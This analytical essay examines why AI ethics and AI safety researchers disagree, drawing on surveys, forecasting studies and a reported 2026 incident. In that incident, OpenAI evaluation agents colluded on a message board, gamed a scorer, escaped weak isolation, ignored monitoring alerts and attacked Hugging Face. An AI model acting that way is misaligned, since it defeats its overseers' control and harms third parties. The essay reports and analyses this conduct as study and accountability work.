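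In a later CNN interview, described in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru criticised discussing AI mainly as a national security issue. She wants the public to help decide which systems companies build and who is responsible for them, and fears that the security framing takes those decisions out of public debate. That framing also draws attention away from discrimination and opaque decisions, which harmed people before the attack and still do.

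### What each description explains

Khlaaf attributes the agents' cooperation to their training, since AI companies train agents to work together and advertise that they do. The language of the messages reminded her of hacker forums from the early 2000s, which were probably in the training data. OpenAI's findings partly support her. The company said that it trains its agents to communicate, but it had not intended them to do so as much as they did, and this unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training".

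Her explanation accounts for some of the agents' behaviour better than the idea that each was only chasing its own score. Some agents ended their runs early so that the others could see how the scorer reacted, which makes sense for agents trained to cooperate but not for selfish ones. Her explanation has more trouble with an agent quoted in a LessWrong thread on the report, which decided not to take part and called what it saw malicious. If training had simply produced this behaviour, that agent should have joined in too.

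The hardest problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that came up on the message board, so a hard problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Someone who thinks of the agents as pursuing a goal would expect this, because the agents looked for another route where the intended one failed. Someone who blames the set-up would also expect it, because OpenAI chose to give the agents both problems that might be unsolvable and far more computation than its customers can use.

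The two accounts conflict less than their supporters suggest, because the attack probably required both capable models and careless isolation. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, the same models could not have reached Hugging Face. With the same careless isolation, models from a year earlier would probably have failed or given up.

The two accounts lead to different expectations. OpenAI can fix the problem with isolation and monitoring that engineers already understand if the main cause was carelessness, but each new model will test those defences harder if it was the models' persistence. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which Nguyen, a co-author of a Princeton report on the attack, wrote with three colleagues, states that no evidence suggests the agents could not have been controlled. That seems right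 about the July attack, but it does not show that the same controls would hold against a model that tried to hide from people as hard as these agents tried to fool a scorer.

Khlaaf also says that the attack used millions of dollars' worth of computing, so only a few AI companies and states could repeat it. States could already hire human hackers, and she concludes that OpenAI itself was the threat. The Nation warns instead that criminals could direct a similar group of agents at government websites or water treatment plants. Khlaaf's argument holds while such an attack costs millions, but the computing needed for a given level of ability has tended to get cheaper.

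### Whether agent language protected OpenAI

In 2023 the critics argued that talk of autonomous machines lets companies escape blame. They supported this claim mostly with reasoning, but the attack provides some evidence. The clearest example is from another PBS programme, *Washington Week*, where the journalist Josh Tyrangiel said that the world had now seen AI commit a felony. His host, Jeffrey Goldberg, added "Not OpenAI, the company, but A.I. itself", and Tyrangiel agreed. Prosecutors cannot charge a language model, so this description leaves nobody to answer for a serious crime.

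The limits on METR and Redwood's work are stronger evidence than a remark on television. Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage went and whether the company's own investigation was sound. Greenblatt openly acknowledges these limits, and neither organisation took payment. But their account of the attack, the best-known independent one, was about the agents because OpenAI had allowed them to study little else.

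Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that investigators begin with the company's decisions. They put together this sequence, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Shut nothing down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had raised an alert about the evaluation | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
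| 5 July | Agents had gained high-level control of an internal system | Made partial repairs and resumed the work on 7 July |
| 20 July | Its models had attacked Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on 23 July, but found one version still running on 29 July |

If an investigator asks why a model behaved as it did, OpenAI can answer that nobody fully understands such models. But if she asks who let the work resume on 7 July, it would have to name someone. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

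However, the table also shows why describing the agents can help to establish blame. The warnings in May and June were about what agents had done, and they suggest that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. An account of the attack that left out the agents' behaviour would make the company's decision on 7 July look better than it was.

The official response also counts against the strongest form of the critics' claim. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had opened inquiries, all directed at companies. The FTC's inquiry is the weakest example because it covers the whole industry and, according to Axios, began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Even The Contrarian grants that the excitement over rogue agents had more lawmakers talking seriously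 about regulation.

Opening an inquiry is easy, though, and Nguyen and colleagues complain that much of the public language about these inquiries also describes rogue agents. A better test will come if OpenAI argues in its defense that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did. If that argument succeeds despite the warnings in May and June, the critics will have been right that the wording has practical consequences.

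OpenAI has not blamed the software alone. In a statement read on PBS, it said that its models' behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be" and that the attack should never have happened. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities, paused the training of its most advanced models and postponed its next release. It took these steps voluntarily, but according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, it had decided not to disclose an earlier incident involving a wiki. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes.

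Six companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". Gebru made her complaint about self-policing on Democracy Now! two days later.

The accord fits her prediction that the companies would avoid binding rules, but it is weaker evidence that agent language helped them do so. The same attack, described in the same alarming words, also led Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to introduce a ban on superintelligence. Trump's dislike of regulation and the wish to stay ahead of China explain a voluntary accord at least as well as any choice of words does.

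### Demands for an investigation with real powers

People who disagreed about the agents wanted similar things from OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the attack the first by an autonomous agent and asked for complete records that independent researchers could study (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). On LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, a commenter criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency investigating transport accidents has, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant it after a serious incident.

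Khlaaf, who used to audit nuclear plants, wants much the same thing. She objects to voluntary audits in which a company chooses its auditor and decides what to hand over, and would rather copy the rules for aviation, nuclear power and finance. She wants auditors to examine the companies' practices as well as their models.

David Robinson, who had run OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's culture. Robinson thinks AI companies should work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He agrees with Khlaaf about carelessness, but he also expects failures to grow as the systems become more capable. He imagines agents that never need to sleep holding hospital computers to ransom.

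Khlaaf does not share that fear, and she says a nuclear accident such as Chernobyl is a sign of negligence rather than of an intelligent machine. But she had argued for nuclear-style rules while she worked at OpenAI, telling colleagues that she did not expect AI to escape human control, but "if you believe it's going to happen, this is what you do".

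## Whether beliefs about capability drive priorities or justify them

In her remark to her colleagues at OpenAI, Khlaaf assumed that beliefs about capability drive priorities, so that people who expect AI to escape human control should want rules as strict as those for nuclear plants. But each side often suspects the other of adopting beliefs that justify its existing priorities. Critics say that safety advocates believe in superintelligence because it suits their ideology or employers. Safety advocates say that critics deny AI's progress because admitting it would force them to change their priorities.

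### Three explanations

Suppose a survey finds that people who expect very capable AI usually prioritize loss of control, while people who doubt AI will become that capable usually prioritize present harms. At least three explanations would fit this finding.

Beliefs about capability may drive people's priorities, as they do for Anna and Bilal, the invented pair who disagree only about how likely uncontrollable AI is.

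The priorities may instead produce the beliefs. Someone who has spent ten years studying discrimination, or how to control superhuman machines, has reason to hope that this work will stay important. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people demand less evidence for a conclusion they want than for one they don't.

People may also pick up both their beliefs about capability and their priorities from their training, employers and friends, without working out either from the other. A student who joins a fairness laboratory learns which papers to read, which companies to distrust and what to think of people who talk about AGI. A student on a safety fellowship learns different habits.

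| Explanation | If a surprisingly capable model appears | If the person moves to a new job and new friends |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs produce priorities | Her forecast changes, and her priority follows if the change is large enough | Nothing changes unless her new colleagues tell her something she didn't know |
| Priorities produce beliefs | Her priority stays, and she finds a reason to discount the model | Her beliefs stay the same as long as she cares about the same harms |
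| Training and social circles produce both | She waits to see what people around her make of it | Both change |

Motivated reasoning is the hardest of these to establish, because unchanged priorities don't prove it. Suppose Anna gives uncontrollable AI a 1% chance and would change her ranking at 10%, while Bilal starts at 50%. A test result then appears that is four times as likely if such AI is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies Anna's odds by four, from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%. Bilal's estimate rises to 80%. Both have revised their estimates correctly and neither has changed priorities, yet the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 76.

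A second, independent result of the same strength would move Anna's estimate to about 14% and reverse her ranking. One event, such as the attack on Hugging Face, is therefore a poor test of whether somebody is reasoning honestly, and a series of such events is a better one.

### What people in different jobs believe

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average ratings differed a great deal by occupation.

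| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

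Beliefs about capability and about urgency go together here, much as the first explanation predicts. The last row is surprising, though, because the three occupations nearly agree that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, which is central to the "uncontrollable agent" view, but disagree sharply about whether people could still switch it off.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But someone who finds the subject silly is unlikely to read about it, so scepticism could equally be the reason people don't know the research. Some of the links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, another safety concept, had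 a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

The safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, so their averages come from ten people at most. Most of them had been on the same Cambridge fellowship, which also paid for the survey. They may agree because the fellowship chose people who already held these views, because it taught them these views, or because they talked to each other all summer.

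Field's survey also included a small experiment in which people read one of four passages, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, including a vivid story of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. People moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result suggests that a few pages of argument seldom convert an expert, but the experiment didn't test how experts would respond if a machine did something they had thought impossible.

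### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

If people disagreed mainly because they had never properly heard the other side, a long conversation should bring them together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

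The groups argued for eight weeks on a private forum and in video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

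The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because of anything the sceptics said. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out. This counts against a simple version of the first explanation. GPT-4 was a big jump in capability, yet some of the most worried people became slightly less worried after it, because their forecasts also depended on how society would respond.

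The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each one by how far each possible answer would change people's views, weighted by the chance of that answer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so the question accounted for about 5% of their disagreement.

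Even when the average change is small, an estimate could move more in one direction. In one of the report's illustrations, a sceptic who starts at 1% would go to 3.4% if the crux came true and to 0.4% if it didn't. The higher figure is more than triple her starting estimate but still far below 25%.

The two groups agreed closely on one forecast of AI capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Progress in many specific AI abilities was also a weak crux. The groups differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

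Beliefs about capability still mattered, since the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything. But they also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

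Each group also said that one of the most informative things it could learn was whether its own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably more because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than because they want to fit in. Either way, people who trust different colleagues may react to the same event at different times or in different directions.

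### Disagreements on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument about AI into premises, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the roots of each disagreement, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved their other disputes.

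| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in the arguments | Share of root disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun thinks that people can manage the danger from AI as it develops, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems are like. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

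The method can find disputes about values, though it may miss some because speakers often leave them unspoken. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. In arguments about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were over values, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as what lonely people need, but that sample was too small to be sure that values mattered more there than in other arguments. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, although judging which disagreement lies at the root of another is harder than extracting an argument.

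The bigger limitation is that Koçak and colleagues compared arguments within one topic at a time. Two guests discussing extinction will naturally disagree about whether and how it could happen. Someone who calls the subject a distraction from racist software is judging which subject deserves attention, and a comparison within the topic of extinction is poorly suited to detecting that. So the small share for values can't show that values play a small part in the split between AI ethics and AI safety.

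Koçak and colleagues also say that they studied expressed reasoning and make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Someone who chose a side out of loyalty would still defend it with causal arguments and forecasts, because appealing to loyalty would not persuade others.

### One hour at Harvard

Neither a one-time survey nor a set of transcripts can show whether a belief or a priority came first. Researchers need to ask the same people before and after something changes. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this on a small scale in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. At an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience.

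Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
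|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Belief and priority rose together, as the first explanation predicts, and mostly among newcomers. That pattern would help explain why Field's experts barely changed their views. But the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and the speaker helped write the study. People may also have wanted to please him, although they answered anonymously. Kestin and Soares report the two rises for the audience as a whole, which doesn't show that the same people changed on both.

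Before the talk, only 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or higher, but 93% already agreed that it should be a global priority. At least 36% must therefore have put the risk below 40% and still considered it a priority, so they didn't need a high estimate to hold that view.

People may mean different things by their estimates. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six is reasonable if they ask whether one could. Most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance of this kind. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worrier who counts every danger that hasn't been ruled out could therefore know the same things and give very different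 numbers.

None of the four studies compares AI ethics researchers with AI safety researchers. Field's "controllable tool" cluster is not a good substitute for ethics researchers such as Gebru because it includes people who want AGI soon. The institute's sceptics are not a good substitute either, because most of them were superforecasters.

### People who don't fit the pattern

Some people doubt AI's capabilities but still call for strong action. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, reprints a list he drafted in summer 2025 of things language models did badly, such as counting letters and following the rules of chess. He found it laughable that anyone expected all these problems to be solved within three years. Yet he ends by saying that society should work much harder on AI safety, since "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot".

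Marcus fits the first explanation better than he seems. He thinks the present kind of model won't lead to AGI soon, but he doesn't think AGI is centuries away. Part of his alarm also comes from his low opinion of the models, because he fears governments will use unreliable software in wars. Evidence that AI was more reliable would remove one of his reasons for regulation and strengthen another.

Several of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics also wanted action. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. At least on that view, policy didn't depend on who was right about the probability, which the sceptics and the concerned group had spent two months disagreeing about.

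Executives combine the beliefs and priorities the other way round. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned a chance of catastrophe of about 10% to 25% in interviews, while their companies kept building AI. This could be consistent, because an executive who expects a less careful rival to take the lead if she stops may conclude that stopping alone would make things worse. But that conclusion is also convenient for someone who runs an AI company, and outsiders can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she reasoned her way to it. OpenAI paused training in 2026 after its own agents had caused trouble, which suggests that an incident can lead a company to pause even when a 10% estimate has not.

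Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, often expect AGI without being alarmed by it. They differ from safety advocates over whether AI can be controlled. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI "soon" gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while people who never wanted it gave 1.8. Koçak and colleagues found a related argument on the podcast, that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas animals evolved. Somebody who believes this can expect very capable AI and still feel quite safe. Here too, it is unclear whether people want AGI because they believe it can be controlled, or believe it can be controlled because they want it.

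Some people also say that beliefs about capability hardly matter because the policies are the same, as in Khlaaf's case for nuclear-style rules. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some support, since they found that both literatures are concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. If companies are behaving recklessly, a person can want independent audits whether she fears biased hiring or an AI takeover.

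This argument works for people who already think the present course is too dangerous, but not for someone who thinks AGI is remote and AI is useful. She will weigh the harms against the benefits, so whether she supports restricting the technology at all depends on how large she thinks the danger is. The argument also fails where the policies conflict, as they do over openly released models.

### When critics change the list of harms

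In September 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper remarked that the harms people say are neglected had changed from bias to swarms of agents. Her remark can be read as a charge of motivated reasoning. In 2021 critics said that talk of superintelligence distracted people from biased software. If they now say it distracts people from hundreds of agents breaking into companies, they have kept their complaint but replaced their example with one their opponents had warned about.

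Piper's remark doesn't describe Gebru well, because Gebru's priorities have hardly changed. In September, *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an article on the Argentine news site MDZ, reported that she still named algorithmic bias and misinformation as dangers that affect people now. She mentioned discrimination again on CNN, according to Fakti.bg.

Another reply is that a list of present harms should change when the present does. Companies weren't running swarms of agents in 2021, so nobody could have complained about them then, and an honest observer would add them in 2026. It would be suspicious if someone who once ruled such agents out now cited them as a neglected danger without acknowledging the change of mind. Margaret Mitchell comes closest to this, but she published her warning about autonomous agents, with reasons, more than a year before the attack.

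Some critics of AI safety talk have priorities that don't depend on doubts about AI capability. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* is mainly about weapons. It cites a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and argues that stories about disobedient machines help us avoid thinking about obedient ones. A more accurate targeting system would raise the same question about the people who use it, and would be more dangerous in some hands.

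Piper's suspicion is more persuasive when applied to how critics treat news about capability. According to MDZ, Gebru says that OpenAI uses complicated advances in mathematics to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence. She may be right about the company's motives, but if she treats every breakthrough as marketing, she can't count any of them as evidence, which is what the second explanation predicts. However, she also complains that politicians rely on press releases when they could ask expert mathematicians. By that standard, she would have to accept a result as evidence of capability if mathematicians she trusted vouched for it, though she could still think that discrimination mattered more.

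The attack on Hugging Face offers another way to check whether critics' beliefs about capability drive their priorities or justify them. Critics understandably trust a company's admissions more than its boasts, but OpenAI's statement that its agents had broken into another company was both an admission and a boast. A critic who accepts it as proof of negligence but dismisses it as proof of ability needs to explain the difference. Khlaaf was consistent, since she disputed only who was to blame.

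### Missed predictions and the rewards of alarm

People who warn about superintelligence have a track record too. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of "doomers" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's best point is that the doomers expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments. When Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or for drones that act without a human decision, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus thinks years of talk about a world-changing technology helped make the government want it so badly.

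"Nearly without exception" is far too strong a verdict on capability forecasts. Forecasters of every kind have underestimated AI's performance on tests more often than they have overestimated it. Progress in 2025 was about two-thirds as fast as "AI 2027" had predicted, so that forecast was wrong, but not wildly. Marcus's own list also looks dated. In summer 2025 he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted autonomously, but a year later OpenAI's agents spent days on an attack that nobody had asked for.

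Both sides have made wrong predictions, so their responses are more informative than the errors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors openly moved their forecast back by 18 months but still wanted a slowdown. Their priority didn't change with their belief, but it didn't need to. Bilal cares about the next ten years, and an 18-month delay leaves most of that period as dangerous as before. If the forecast date moved back a year every year until 2040 and the demands never changed, it would start to look much more likely that beliefs about capability justify priorities rather than drive them.

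The other charge is that AI companies benefit from raising alarm. The Nation reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Gebru accused the industry's leaders of much the same thing, which she called "regulatory capture". Sacks and Gebru agree on very little else, so a person's view of Anthropic's motives must be fairly independent of their politics and other opinions about AI.

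Marcus's version of this charge weakens it. He says safety advocates wanted to slow AI down but accidentally gave the companies free publicity, which he calls an own goal. If he is right, they weren't raising the alarm for money. The benefit to AI companies therefore can't show why anyone was alarmed.

Motive is a better explanation for the beliefs of people who are paid by AI companies or whose grants depend on AI being dangerous, but even there the evidence is mixed. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon's warning, added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which would be poor advertising. Critics also have something to gain. Gebru won the Right Livelihood Award in 2026 and has a book coming out, while Soares was promoting his at Harvard. Both therefore have a reason to keep their beliefs, so these incentives aren't evidence of who is right.

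Money may be the least important motive. Bengio knew an argument for years before it alarmed him, perhaps partly because he enjoyed his research.

### Which explanation fits best

Training and social circles probably explain more of the difference between the two groups than either of the other explanations. The groups publish in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they collected most of the safety papers from laboratories and individual researchers. Defining the fields by these sources exaggerates the separation. However, Roytburg and Miller, who used keywords instead, also found that most people co-author with others in their own field. Field's clusters also show that ideas with no strict logical connection occur together in the same people. Eighty hours of argument hardly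 changed the sceptics' views, though they said they would learn a lot if their peers changed their minds.

The main weakness of this explanation is that people choose their circles. A student who already fears superintelligence is more likely to apply for a safety fellowship, and one who saw a relative lose benefits because of a faulty program may prefer a fairness laboratory. The circle may then preserve a difference that began with a belief or an experience. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that studying the communities themselves would take anthropological or sociological research, which they did not attempt.

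Beliefs about capability change some people's priorities. Bengio is the clearest case, and the columnist at The Star and perhaps the newcomers at Harvard are others. They had either already accepted the argument but did not see it as urgent, or had no settled view. This seems to happen less often to people with a long public record on either side.

Motivated reasoning surely affects both groups, as it affects most people, but it is the least satisfactory of the three explanations on its own. It can explain how someone protects a priority, but explaining why one person wanted to protect her work on discrimination and another her work on superintelligence also requires looking at their values, their training or the people they know.

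This ranking deserves only moderate confidence, with perhaps a two in three chance that training and social circles explain more of the gap than evidence about capability does. A better study could settle much of the question at modest cost. Researchers would ask several hundred people from both fields to forecast the next leading model's results on tests they accept as fair, to divide an imaginary budget between present harms and loss of control, and to name a test result that would change how they divided it. After the model came out, the researchers would ask for the budget again, and they would keep asking people who changed jobs. If people changed their budgets when the result they had named occurred, that would suggest beliefs about capability matter more than this ranking implies. If they instead explained why they had named the wrong result, that would suggest a larger role for motivated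 reasoning. If hardly anyone changed their budget until they changed employers, that would be strong evidence that the dispute isn't really about what AI can do.
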